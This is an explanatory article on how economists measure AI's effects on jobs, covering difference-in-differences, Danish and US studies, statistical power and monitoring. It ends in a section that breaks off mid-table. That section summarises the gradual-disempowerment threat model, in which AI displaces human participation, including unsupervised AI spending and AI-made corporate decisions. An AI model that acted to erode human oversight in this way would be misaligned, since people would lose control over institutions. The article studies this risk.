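A legal ban or a technical fault can interrupt AI use at many firms at once, for reasons unrelated to their plans. In spring 2023, OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. Researchers can use difference-in-differences to compare Italian workers with similar workers in neighbouring countries before and after the ban. The compliers are people who stopped using chatbots because of the ban, which excludes anyone who disguised their location or switched to another chatbot.

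This approach suits outcomes that can change within hours or days, such as how much code programmers complete. Hiring is a poor choice, because an employer who expects the tool back within a month has little reason to recruit someone in the meantime. An interruption also measures the effect of losing AI, which can differ from the effect of adopting it. A company that has reorganised its work around AI could lose more output during an outage than it gained by adopting the tool, since its staff may no longer have the old procedures to fall back on.

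## From effects on firms to effects on the whole economy

In Denmark, employment at small firms that adopted AI ended up about 15% below its earlier trend, yet Danmarks Nationalbank sees no marked change in the country's total employment. Both can be true, because comparing firms gives only a relative effect. To estimate how many jobs AI has created or destroyed overall, researchers also need to know how it affected employment in the comparison group.

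### Why the common effect cancels

Suppose AI changes employment by c% in every occupation, and by a further d% in exposed ones. Everything else, such as interest rates, changes employment by g% in both groups, as parallel trends requires. Then

change in exposed occupations = g + c + d

change in other occupations = g + c

difference = d

The common effect c could be negative, as in a general hiring freeze in anticipation of AI, or positive if AI made goods cheaper and people spent the savings on other things. Either way, the subtraction removes it. If p is the share of workers in exposed occupations, AI's effect on total employment is

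total effect = c + p × d

Difference-in-differences estimates d, and employment records give p. In a regression, the time fixed effects absorb c together with g, so a larger dataset of the same kind would not reveal c. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

In the three invented cases below, exposed and other occupations each start with 100,000 workers, and employment would not have changed without AI.

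| Workers afterwards, thousands (invented) | c | Exposed | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs disappear | 0 | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Jobs move | +5% | 95 | 105 | 200 |
| Demand grows | +10% | 100 | 110 | 210 |

The estimate is −10% in all three cases, but total employment falls by 5% in the first, stays level in the second and rises by 5% in the third. In the third case, AI has not reduced employment in any occupation. Anyone who converts a relative estimate into a number of jobs lost assumes that c is zero.

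### How one firm's AI affects another

Firms that adopt AI affect other firms partly through the people they don't hire. In their June slides, Bonin and colleagues report that employment developed well at Danish firms that never adopted AI. They suggest that AI is spreading slowly enough, compared with ordinary job turnover, that people find work elsewhere.

Workers who find jobs elsewhere can still lose income. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because some took jobs in lower-paying sectors. If a graduate takes a job in a shop instead of a bank, total employment is the same but the graduate is worse off.

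Adopters can also take business from rivals, so comparing the two can give an estimated effect with the wrong sign. Suppose two translation agencies have 100 employees each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins many of the other's customers. It needs fewer people per document but has far more documents, so it grows to 110 employees while its rival shrinks to 80. Someone comparing the agencies would estimate that AI created 30 jobs at the adopter, but together the agencies have lost 10. Some of the growth among Ramp's heaviest AI spenders could have happened this way.

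Customers who pay less for translation can spend more on other things, which creates work in businesses that may never use AI. Cheaper translation may also make new products worthwhile, and new firms may form to sell them. But people who lose work spend less, so local shops lose sales.

Economists call these knock-on changes general equilibrium effects, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list them among the main difficulties in comparing adopters with other firms. These effects take different amounts of time to appear. A rejected applicant may find another job within weeks, while a new industry can take years to grow, so the common effect in 2026 may not be a good estimate of the effect in 2030.

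### The Danish industry decomposition

Bonin and colleagues also found that industries where more people worked at AI adopters shrank. They attribute only about a quarter of this pattern to adopters falling behind other firms in their own industry. They attribute the rest to these industries having more firms that were shrinking whether or not they had adopted AI.

An invented example gives the same split. The percentages are employment relative to trend.

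| Industry (invented) | Share of staff at adopters | Non-adopters | Adopters | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services | 60% | −6% | −11% | −9% |
| Food processing | 20% | 0% | −5% | −1% |

Legal services did 8 points worse than food processing. In both industries, adopters did 5 points worse than non-adopters. The share of staff working at adopters is 40 percentage points higher in legal services, so adoption accounts for 0.4 × 5 = 2 of the 8 points. The other 6 points arose because even firms without AI shrank in legal services. A researcher with only industry-level data might have attributed all 8 points to AI.

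AI may have caused more or less than the quarter of the decline that the decomposition assigns to adoption. A law firm that doesn't use AI can lose work because its clients now draft contracts with a chatbot, and the decomposition would count that loss in the other three quarters. According to the June slides, "always-adopters", presumably firms that already used AI before 2023, drove the industry results. If the decomposition groups them with the other firms, even more of the three quarters could be related to AI. But the adoption quarter may include losses that AI did not cause, since firms chose whether to adopt.

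The researchers say total employment stayed stable because the shrinking adopters employ too few people to affect it. For example, if small adopters employed 3% of Danish workers, a 15% shortfall in their employment would reduce the total by 0.45%, even if nobody found another job. This differs from the explanation that people found work elsewhere, and we can't tell from the total alone which matters more. Danish registers could help researchers find out by letting them follow graduates of the courses from which small adopters used to recruit.

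The total may become more informative as AI spreads. Among the surveyed firms, AI use rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025. If the later adopters also cut back on hiring, many more people will be looking for jobs elsewhere, and there will be fewer firms without AI to employ them.

### From local to national effects of robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, went all the way from local comparisons to a national total for an earlier technology, industrial robots. The US gained about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work, and calculated each one's exposure:

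exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local employment × extra robots per thousand workers in that industry)

Acemoglu and Restrepo also adjusted the robot figures for each industry's growth. If a fifth of an area's workers made cars, and car-making gained 10 robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure from that industry would be 2 robots per thousand workers. American factories might buy robots for reasons that also affect jobs, such as a wage dispute, so the study's instrument was the spread of robots in the same industries in five European countries that were ahead of the US in adopting them.

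Comparing areas captures some effects that comparing firms would miss. A welder who moves to a local warehouse still counts as employed, and if a shop assistant loses a job because welders have less to spend, that job counts as lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo found losses in retail, construction and personal services. They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points relative to other areas, or 3.9 jobs per thousand people. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, so the estimate amounts to a little over six jobs per robot.

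This is still a relative effect. Robots in Detroit make cars cheaper in Texas, and shareholders all over the country receive the profits. In simplified form, Acemoglu and Restrepo's model is

change in local employment = local effect × exposure + effects of national income, profits and prices

The regression estimates only the local effect of robots. Calculating their effect on the whole economy requires assumptions about how areas trade with each other. In the model used for this calculation, goods move between areas at no cost, capital moves freely, and robots save the same proportion of costs everywhere.

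Acemoglu and Restrepo took several of the numbers in their model from other research, including a 30% cost saving from robots and an estimate that each robot does the work of three people. They chose the remaining two, how strongly people's willingness to work responds to pay and how easily the supply of robots can expand, so that the model reproduced their local estimates for both jobs and wages. They could then use the model to calculate the national effect.

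| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Relative to other areas | National |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in work | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | About 6 | 3.3 |

Benefits shared between areas therefore offset about half of the local job losses. The national loss came to about 400,000 jobs.

The model also implies that the number of robots should have grown by 136%, close to the actual 139%. The national results change little with other plausible values for the borrowed numbers. The choice of years matters somewhat more, as the national employment effect is −0.15 percentage points with data up to 2014, instead of −0.20. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the loss from one more robot per thousand workers at 0.18 to 0.34 points. None of these checks tests the model's structure, and Acemoglu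 and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones.

### Could economists repeat this for AI?

Researchers could do the same calculation for AI as for robots, but most of the inputs would be less reliable. Companies can count their robots, whereas most surveys record AI use only as a yes or no. The car industry had 38% of all robots, so some areas received many and others almost none. AI is in offices everywhere, and the places that use it most also tend to have more technology firms.

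Local losses would also be harder to find. If an insurer in Ohio replaces a call centre in Arizona with AI, the job losses are in a different area from the adoption. Office services are easier to sell over long distances than haircuts or building work, so more of AI's effect would be in the part of the equation that comes from assumptions.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's instrument worked because European factories adopted robots earlier than American ones. ChatGPT reached most rich countries at about the same time, so it is harder to use adoption in some countries as an instrument for adoption in another. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main comparison also covered 17 years, during which the cost savings from robots were reasonably well understood. AI tools have changed so much since 2022 that a cost saving measured in one year may be out of date by the next.

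Such a model would still be useful for comparing scenarios, such as what happens to total employment if AI cuts the cost of office work by 10% or by 40%. Bonin and colleagues list a macroeconomic model as part of their continuing work. Its results would depend at least as much on its assumptions about prices and new demand as on the Danish firm data.

### Judging a total against its past trend

A national total includes the common effect, but also the effects of everything else that happened. There is no comparison group to show what the total would have been without AI, so researchers have to predict it.

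Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a prediction of this kind by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and a group called RAISE US. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If the number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, there would be about 33.4 million, so 1.5 million are "missing". White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

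The missing 1.5 million is about 4.5% of the predicted total. Growth only about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than the old trend would produce the whole gap over nearly seven years. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The figure would reflect any large loss of office jobs to AI, but it can't separate that loss from an ordinary slowdown. It also leaves out any jobs that AI created outside office work.

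### The Budget Lab's occupational mix

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, looked instead at how workers are distributed across occupations. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, written for Brookings by members of the research team, reports that the shares of US workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure stayed steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations did not rise either. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did after computers or the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

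The Budget Lab has continued to update this work. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Budget Lab's October 2026 analysis found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment.

Its researchers compare their method to a fire alarm that might miss a small fire on the stove but would certainly detect a burning house. Job losses among young workers are an example of an effect the method might miss. Suppose exposed occupations employ half of all workers and lose young staff equal to 1% of total employment, roughly what the ADP gap would imply if it applied nationally. The exposed occupations' share of employment would fall only from 50% to 49.5%.

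The method could also miss a large job loss that is spread evenly across occupations. If AI reduced employment by 5% in every occupation, each occupation's share of employment would stay the same, just as difference-in-differences cancels an effect common to all groups. The overall unemployment rate would probably rise in that case, so the Budget Lab's results are most reassuring when read together with that rate.

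### Graduates in the summer of 2026

Reduced hiring might show up sooner among new graduates than in the whole workforce. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the US household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Their unemployment rate is normally nearly 2 percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers.

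The researchers found no spike, and unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Official unemployment generally leaves out people who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks. Including these "sidelined" graduates makes the rate nearly 2 percentage points higher, but this broader rate also did not rise significantly in 2026. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in 2026 in occupations that offer more remote work.

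Comparing one summer with another does not cancel out an effect that AI has on all young people, so a sudden rise in their unemployment would have been visible. A gradual rise would have been easier to miss. If graduate unemployment had been 5%, 6%, 7% and 8% in the four earlier summers and 9% in 2026, the 2026 rate would be only 2.5 points above the earlier average, even though unemployment had risen by 4 points. According to SIEPR, new graduates' unemployment had already risen by 1.6 points to 5.6% by early 2026.

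Comparing graduates with people who have no degree can also hide an effect of AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. But graduates who can't find office work may take jobs that would otherwise have gone to people without degrees, so unemployment could rise in both groups even if AI had affected only graduate jobs. This is possible given the moves into lower-paying sectors reported in the Census Bureau paper, although a weak job market for everyone is a simpler explanation.

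Unemployment figures also miss graduates who settle for worse jobs, so Fairlie and Wu's result is compatible with the Census Bureau's finding of lower earnings. The result is mainly evidence against the prediction that AI would suddenly leave the class of 2026 without work.

### Asking executives

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms, mostly between November 2025 and January 2026. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years.

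This method needs no comparison group, because the executives estimate what would have happened without AI. They know about plans that never appear in payroll data, such as a decision not to fill a post. But they may not know that a customer left because a competitor used AI, or that junior managers stopped asking for new recruits. The 90% figure is also consistent with a noticeable effect on total employment. If the other 10% of firms were of average size and had cut staff by 5%, employment across all the firms would be 0.5% lower.

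The executives expected AI to reduce employment at their own firms by 0.7% on average over the next three years, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. US employees who answered the same question expected a rise of 0.5%. Executives of large firms expected bigger cuts than executives of small firms did, whereas in Denmark the shortfall so far has been at small firms that adopted AI.

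Yotzov and colleagues point out that 1.75 million is not a forecast of how far total employment will fall. They could not survey firms that don't exist yet, and they did not ask executives to predict how higher incomes from AI would affect demand. The same executives regularly report their actual staff numbers in the US and UK surveys, so researchers can later check whether the firms that expected the largest cuts made them.

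## Delays and statistical power

A study may find no effect of AI on jobs or pay because there was none, because the effect is still building up, or because it is too small for the data to reveal. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 US finance chiefs and other financial executives, who expected AI to reduce employment by just under 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs. US payrolls outside farming have grown by a little under 0.9% a year since late 2022. A loss of 0.4% would take away nearly half of a year's growth, but total employment would still rise, and the slower growth would look the same as an ordinary slowdown.

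### Hiring changes before headcount

A firm's headcount is a stock and its quarterly hiring is a flow, so a large change in hiring can take years to make a visible difference to headcount. In the Copilot study, Raymond and Dillon estimated that technical hiring fell from 55 to 39 people a quarter at the firms that adopted Copilot because of a contract review. The average firm in their sample has about 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires a quarter is only 0.2% of headcount.

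The same 16 hires a quarter are about 2% of the average firm's 823 technical staff. But the review did not lead most reviewed firms to adopt, so the average loss across all of them is much smaller. Raymond and Dillon calculate that the 7.6% fall in hiring at reviewed firms means 1.35 fewer technical recruits a month. Over a year this also happens to come to 16, which would lower technical headcount by about 2%. Their calculation applies the full 7.6% to all twelve months, but hiring began to fall only after about five, so the expected loss after one year is closer to 1%.

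Suppose hiring at a firm falls permanently by a share x, and a share s of its staff leave each year. If the firm previously replaced everyone who left, its headcount after t years falls short by

shortfall = x × (1 − (1 − s)ᵗ)

The table applies this to a 10% fall in hiring.

| Years after hiring falls by 10% | Shortfall if 20% of staff leave each year | Shortfall if 40% leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
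| 3 | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 9.9% |

With 20% annual turnover, only a fifth of the eventual loss has happened after a year. The loss appears sooner in groups with high turnover, so a general cut in hiring shows up first among workers aged 22 to 25.

### The productivity J-curve

AI may also take time to change how many people firms want to employ. Firms first have to train staff, rewrite procedures and check whether the new tools work, and they pay for this before they see results. Measured productivity therefore dips before rising above its starting point, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

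Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce 100 units a year. In the first year with AI, five of them stop their usual work to redesign how the firm operates, and output falls to 95. Two years later, all 100 are back at their usual work and produce 110. The redesigned process is an asset, like a new machine, but accounts mostly record the cost of building it as an ordinary expense. Productivity therefore looks too low while the firm is building the asset and too high once it is in use. If demand has not grown by then, the firm needs only 91 people to produce the original 100 units, but a study of the first year would have found no job losses.

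Humlum and Vestergaard see signs of such a dip in Denmark, where employers spent heavily on training and integration but pay and hours did not measurably change. They cite the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The US finance chiefs' answers contain a similar gap. Those at firms with fewer than 500 employees expected AI to raise output per worker by about 3% in 2026, but their forecasts for revenue and staff implied a rise of only 1.6%. Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to gains that have yet to reach revenue. Executives may also overrate the tools.

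Planned AI spending gives some reason to doubt that most firms are in the middle of a costly reorganisation. The median small firm in the survey planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and small firms' AI spending goes mostly on subscriptions, services and training. However, that figure would not include staff time spent redesigning work.

The J-curve can also excuse any null result, since one can always say that the gains will come later. But it does predict that effects should appear first where AI use began earliest. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the Danish study, looked separately at workers who had used chatbots within a year of ChatGPT's release and found no effect on their earnings by June 2024. That left little time for a delayed effect to appear. The Danish central bank's estimates for firms that adopted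 AI in 2023 fit the prediction better, because the shortfall in employment kept growing. However, the bank's method of extending each firm's earlier trend could also produce a growing gap.

Data from software companies show the causes of the delay in more detail. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings at 718 firms. AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully reach software output or employment. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check changes before the firm accepts them. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

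If a team can write ten changes a week and review ten, a tool that lets it write fifteen adds nothing to its output until it can review more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort in software production is 0.25, which is so low that more of one can hardly make up for a shortage of the other. They found a moderate increase in new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of apps. Firms could remove the review bottleneck by reorganising or by using AI that reviews code reliably, and effects on employment might then arrive quite suddenly.

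### The smallest effect a study would usually find

Even an effect that has already happened can be hard to see. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would usually find, where "usually" means in four cases out of five. It depends on the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

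An estimate is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the estimate would fall below the threshold by chance half the time. If the true effect were another 0.84 standard errors larger, the chance of a significant result would rise from 50% to 80%.

The next table applies the formula to results from earlier sections. The Copilot figures are in log points and compare reviewed firms with those still waiting. The ADP figures are percentage-point differences in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations.

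| Outcome | Estimate | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot study, technical headcount | −1.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Copilot study, technical hires | −7.9 | 3.8 | 10.6 |
| ADP data, ages 22–25 | −17.9 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| ADP data, ages 26–30 | −4.8 | 3.3 | 9.3 |

We can learn little from the null result for technical headcount, because the study had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the loss of about 2% that Raymond and Dillon expected. They suggest that the gap would reach the 3.5% needed for significance after about two years, but the study would still miss a true gap of that size half the time. Reaching 5% would take more than two and a half years at the same pace, and by then hardly any firms would still be waiting for a review.

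Low power also means that significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect. In the Copilot study, an estimate for technical hires had to reach about 7.4 log points to be significant. If the true effect were a fall of 5, every significant estimate of a fall would overstate it by about half or more. The estimate of −7.9 is only just past the threshold, so it may well overstate the fall. The ADP estimate for the youngest workers is far above its minimum detectable effect, so exaggeration is much less of a concern there.

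An analysis of the ADP data for workers aged 26 to 30 would miss a true gap of 6 points more than half the time. The 95% range of a null result is therefore more informative than whether that range includes zero. For technical headcount in the Copilot study, the range runs from a fall of about 5% to a rise of about 2%, so the result is consistent with both a serious loss of jobs and no loss.

### Pass-through from saved time to pay

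The Danish study's null result for earnings is much more precise, since it excludes average effects above 2%. Whether that is precise enough depends on how large an effect we should expect. In the 2025 version, chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that between 3% and 7% of such savings reached workers' pay, a share that economists call pass-through. The expected effect on pay is then

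2.8% × 0.03 = 0.08% to 2.8% × 0.07 = 0.2%

The 2% limit is at least ten times as large. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge in a footnote that their register data cannot detect pass-through this small. If the standard error is about 1%, as a limit of 2% suggests, it would have to be about 14 times smaller to detect an effect of 0.2%. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the survey would need around 200 times as many respondents, or 5 million people, which is more than the number of workers in Denmark.

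The pass-through figure is uncertain because it relies on workers' own estimates of how much time chatbots saved them and how much chatbots changed their earnings. About 97% said their earnings had not changed, but few people know what they would have earned without chatbots. Careless answers about time savings would also weaken the measured link between time savings and pay, making pass-through look too low. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a Swedish study in which workers received 26% of their individual productivity gains. Even at that rate, chatbots would raise pay by only 0.7%.

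The null result does exclude full pass-through of productivity gains to pay. In a perfectly competitive labour market, pay would rise in line with productivity, by about 2.8%, and the registers would probably have shown it. The finding is therefore good evidence that workers did not receive most of the value of the time they saved, but it is not evidence that chatbots saved no time.

A similar calculation applies to employment. In the 2025 version, encouragement raised chatbot use by 36 percentage points. If every user saved 2.8% of their time and employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment at workplaces that encouraged use would fall by 0.36 × 2.8%, or about 1%, relative to other workplaces. Users with encouragement reported saving more time, which would bring the gap closer to the study's 2% limit. The comparison might therefore not have detected job cuts even if employers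 had converted all the saved time into them.

### Annual accounts and monthly registers

In their Danish analysis, Bonin and colleagues used a monthly wage register and found that adopters were 6% below trend after two years. They repeated the analysis on the same firms using annual accounts, the source that most studies of AI adoption rely on, and the confidence bands ran from roughly −8% to +5%. That range includes both the 6% decline and zero, so someone with only the annual accounts would have reported no significant effect.

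The bands contain the 6% shortfall but not the 11% shortfall found by late 2025, although Bonin and colleagues describe them as wide enough to contain everything they report. A band this wide implies a standard error of about 3.3% and a minimum detectable effect of about 9%, so annual accounts could probably reveal the 11% shortfall once they cover that period.

Annual data are especially weak here because the method extends each firm's trend from 2021 and 2022. The monthly register gives 24 observations for estimating that trend, while annual accounts give two. A line fitted to two points passes through both, so any error in them becomes part of the trend. If each figure has an independent error of 1%, the predicted figure for 2024 has a typical error of about 3.6%. Averaging across thousands of firms reduces this error but does not remove it.

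### False alarms from monthly monitoring

Monthly data also make it tempting to test for an effect every month and announce one as soon as a test finds it. If AI has no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and each additional test raises the overall chance of at least one. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) describes the same problem in cancer trials that are checked repeatedly for early results. The table gives its figures for evenly spaced tests on accumulating data.

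| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level | Threshold that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

After 50 tests, or about four years of monthly data, the chance of a false alarm is 32%. The risk grows more slowly than it would with 50 separate datasets, because each test reuses most of the data from the one before.

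Pocock's correction requires stronger evidence at every test. With 20 planned tests, a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.0075, so the estimate must be about 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. This raises the minimum detectable effect at any one test from 2.8 to about 3.5 standard errors. According to *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, the O'Brien-Fleming rule instead starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 at the last of five tests. That suits a drug trial whose organisers mainly care about the final result, but it would suit an early-warning system less well because it makes early alarms the hardest to trigger.

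These rules require a planned number of tests, but nobody knows how long economists will need to monitor AI. Newer "anytime-valid" tests don't require the number to be set in advance. They work like a series of bets against the claim that AI has had no effect. The researcher starts with an imaginary $1 and bets each month at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. A gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. The test rejects the claim if the researcher's total reaches $20, so the chance of ever rejecting it by mistake is at most 5%.

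To set fair odds, the researcher can rank each new month's estimate among all the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the new estimate is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Suppose the bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 if the new estimate falls in the lower half and by 0.5 if it falls in the upper half. Starting from $1, it would take eight months in a row in the lower half to set off the alarm, at which point the stake would have grown to about $26.

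Van Meer and Koning (2025) proposed the method in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* and tried it on simulated difference-in-differences data. Repeated ordinary tests gave false alarms in up to 20% of simulations, while the new tests stayed below 5% even after 1,000 periods. The new tests were somewhat less likely to detect a real effect at any given date than a single test planned for that date.

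The ranking is fair only if the months are interchangeable when AI has no effect. Employment data often break this condition because bad months tend to follow bad months. Van Meer and Koning reduce the problem by averaging several periods into a block, which also leaves fewer chances to raise an alarm. A steady drift is harder to deal with, because sequential tests protect against false alarms caused by chance but not those caused by confounders. For example, young workers' employment in exposed jobs was already falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT, and a sequential test could raise an alarm just because that fall continued.

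Monitoring many groups creates more false alarms. The ADP study follows six age groups in five exposure quintiles, or 30 combinations. If AI affected none of them, testing each at the 5% level would still produce an average of 1.5 false positives. For trials with several outcomes, Pocock advised giving one of them priority. A monitoring project could similarly name its main group and outcome before the data arrive.

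### Fewer firms without AI

Waiting for more data normally makes an estimate more precise, but as AI spreads, waiting also leaves fewer non-users to compare with users. Bonin and colleagues identified firms that first used AI in 2023. Researchers can't do the same for other EU countries because the EU's statistical office dropped its questions about AI in 2022, and later surveys can't fully replace the missing data.

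The loss of precision is small at first. With a fixed number of otherwise similar firms, the standard error is proportional to

1 ÷ √(share of adopters × share of non-adopters)

The minimum detectable effect is smallest when half the firms have adopted AI and barely larger at 43%, the share in the Danish survey in 2025. At 95% it is 2.3 times as large as with an even split, so a study that could have detected a 5% effect would detect only effects above about 11%. A more serious problem is that the 5% of firms that have not adopted may be firms whose work AI cannot help with, or firms too short of money to change anything, and neither kind shows what would have happened to adopters without AI.

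Even when every firm uses some AI, researchers can compare heavy users with light users, or firms that receive a new product early with firms that receive it later. These comparisons answer a narrower question, because the effect of moving from last year's model to this year's differs from the effect of having AI at all.

### Products that change before results arrive

The Copilot study appeared in November 2026, but its data end in June 2025. Two months after the data end, Anthropic launched the business version of Claude Code, an agent that can carry out whole programming tasks. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that any single study captures only one generation of products.

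*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Savelieva, 2026) studies newer tools, Claude Code and a similar agent from GitHub, which tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers gained access to in early 2026. Engineers who adopted them completed about 24% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, than they would have otherwise. The study came out in July, within months of the rollout, because pull requests respond to a new tool almost at once. Hiring takes longer to respond, and headcount takes longer still. Evidence about the outcomes that matter most to workers is therefore the most likely to describe an obsolete product. Savelieva notes that a completed pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. Given the review bottleneck, the difference could be large.

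We can't assume that newer tools have the same effects as Copilot, only larger. An agent that takes over a junior programmer's work could reduce hiring further, while one that makes software much cheaper could lead firms to commission far more of it.

Product changes also make it harder to interpret an event study in which the effect grows over time. If hiring is 3% lower one year after adoption and 9% lower after three, firms may be adjusting slowly to the tool they bought, or the tool may have improved. Comparing firms that adopted at different dates can help distinguish these explanations. If the effect after twelve months is larger for firms that adopted in 2025 than for those that adopted in 2023, better products are a plausible reason, though late adopters may differ from early ones in other ways.

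### How long it took to measure the China trade shock

Economists have been late to measure a large structural change before. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its exports to the US grew rapidly. US manufacturing employment fell by almost 3 million between the end of 2000 and the end of 2003. Monthly statistics recorded the fall at the time, but the US also had a recession in 2001, and factories had been raising output per worker for decades. Much research in the 1990s had concluded that trade with poorer countries had only modest effects on American workers.

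The study that did most to change this view, by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, appeared in a journal in 2013, nearly twelve years after China joined the World Trade Organization. They compared 722 local labour markets by how much their industries competed with Chinese imports. To separate Chinese supply from American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries as an instrument. They attributed about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. In 2016 a larger group including all three estimated that the US lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to this competition between 1999 and 2011.

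The job losses were public within weeks, but establishing their cause took much longer. Part of the delay came from the data, since the 2013 study relied on census records for 1990 and 2000 and on household surveys from 2006 to 2008. Payroll records are available much sooner, and the first ADP study of AI came out less than three years after ChatGPT. Faster data shorten only part of the delay, because economists still have to rule out other causes and agree on a comparison group. Records of AI use also remain patchy, whereas trade economists had detailed customs records of what China sold and to whom.

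The rise in Chinese import competition had levelled off by about 2010, before the best-known estimate of its effects appeared in a journal. Autor, Dorn and Hanson later found that employment in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019.

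## Turning human disempowerment into something measurable

People who worry about gradual disempowerment expect AI to reduce human influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Nobody has a count of human influence comparable to economists' count of jobs, and even with that count, economists take years to establish why the number changed.

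In their view, companies, governments and other institutions serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people, since a company can't run without staff and customers, or a government without taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may protect people more than voting does, and that this is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Their argument forms a chain:

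AI replaces human participation → institutions depend less on people → institutions serve people less

For example, a government funded mainly by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and willing to pay. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies, that reason would weaken, even though everyone could still vote.

Competition could keep human disempowerment going, because firms and states that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't. People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in another. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying for rules that let it replace more. At first people might live well while controlling a shrinking share of resources, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to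 meet even basic needs.

### How much of the chain labour data cover

| Part of the chain | What labour data show | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human participation | Jobs, hiring, hours and pay | Replacement outside paid work, for instance of friends and advisers |
| Institutions depend less on people | Labour's share of income, taxes on wages | What an institution would lose if people stopped cooperating |
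| Institutions serve people less | Almost nothing | Laws, public services, whether votes and protests change anything |

Headcount can be a poor measure of how much an employer depends on its workers. Suppose an insurer's 1,000 clerks handle all its claims, so a strike would stop every payment. The insurer then installs AI that can handle 90% of claims, but keeps all the clerks because of their contracts. Headcount stays the same, but a strike would now delay only a tenth of the payments. Dependence can also rise while employment falls. Several studies of jobs exposed to AI have found that firms are hiring fewer juniors, and a firm that does so may depend more than before on its remaining senior engineers.

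### The proposed metrics

Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate metrics for the economy, culture and the state.

| Area | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; unsupervised spending by AI; how wealth divides between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
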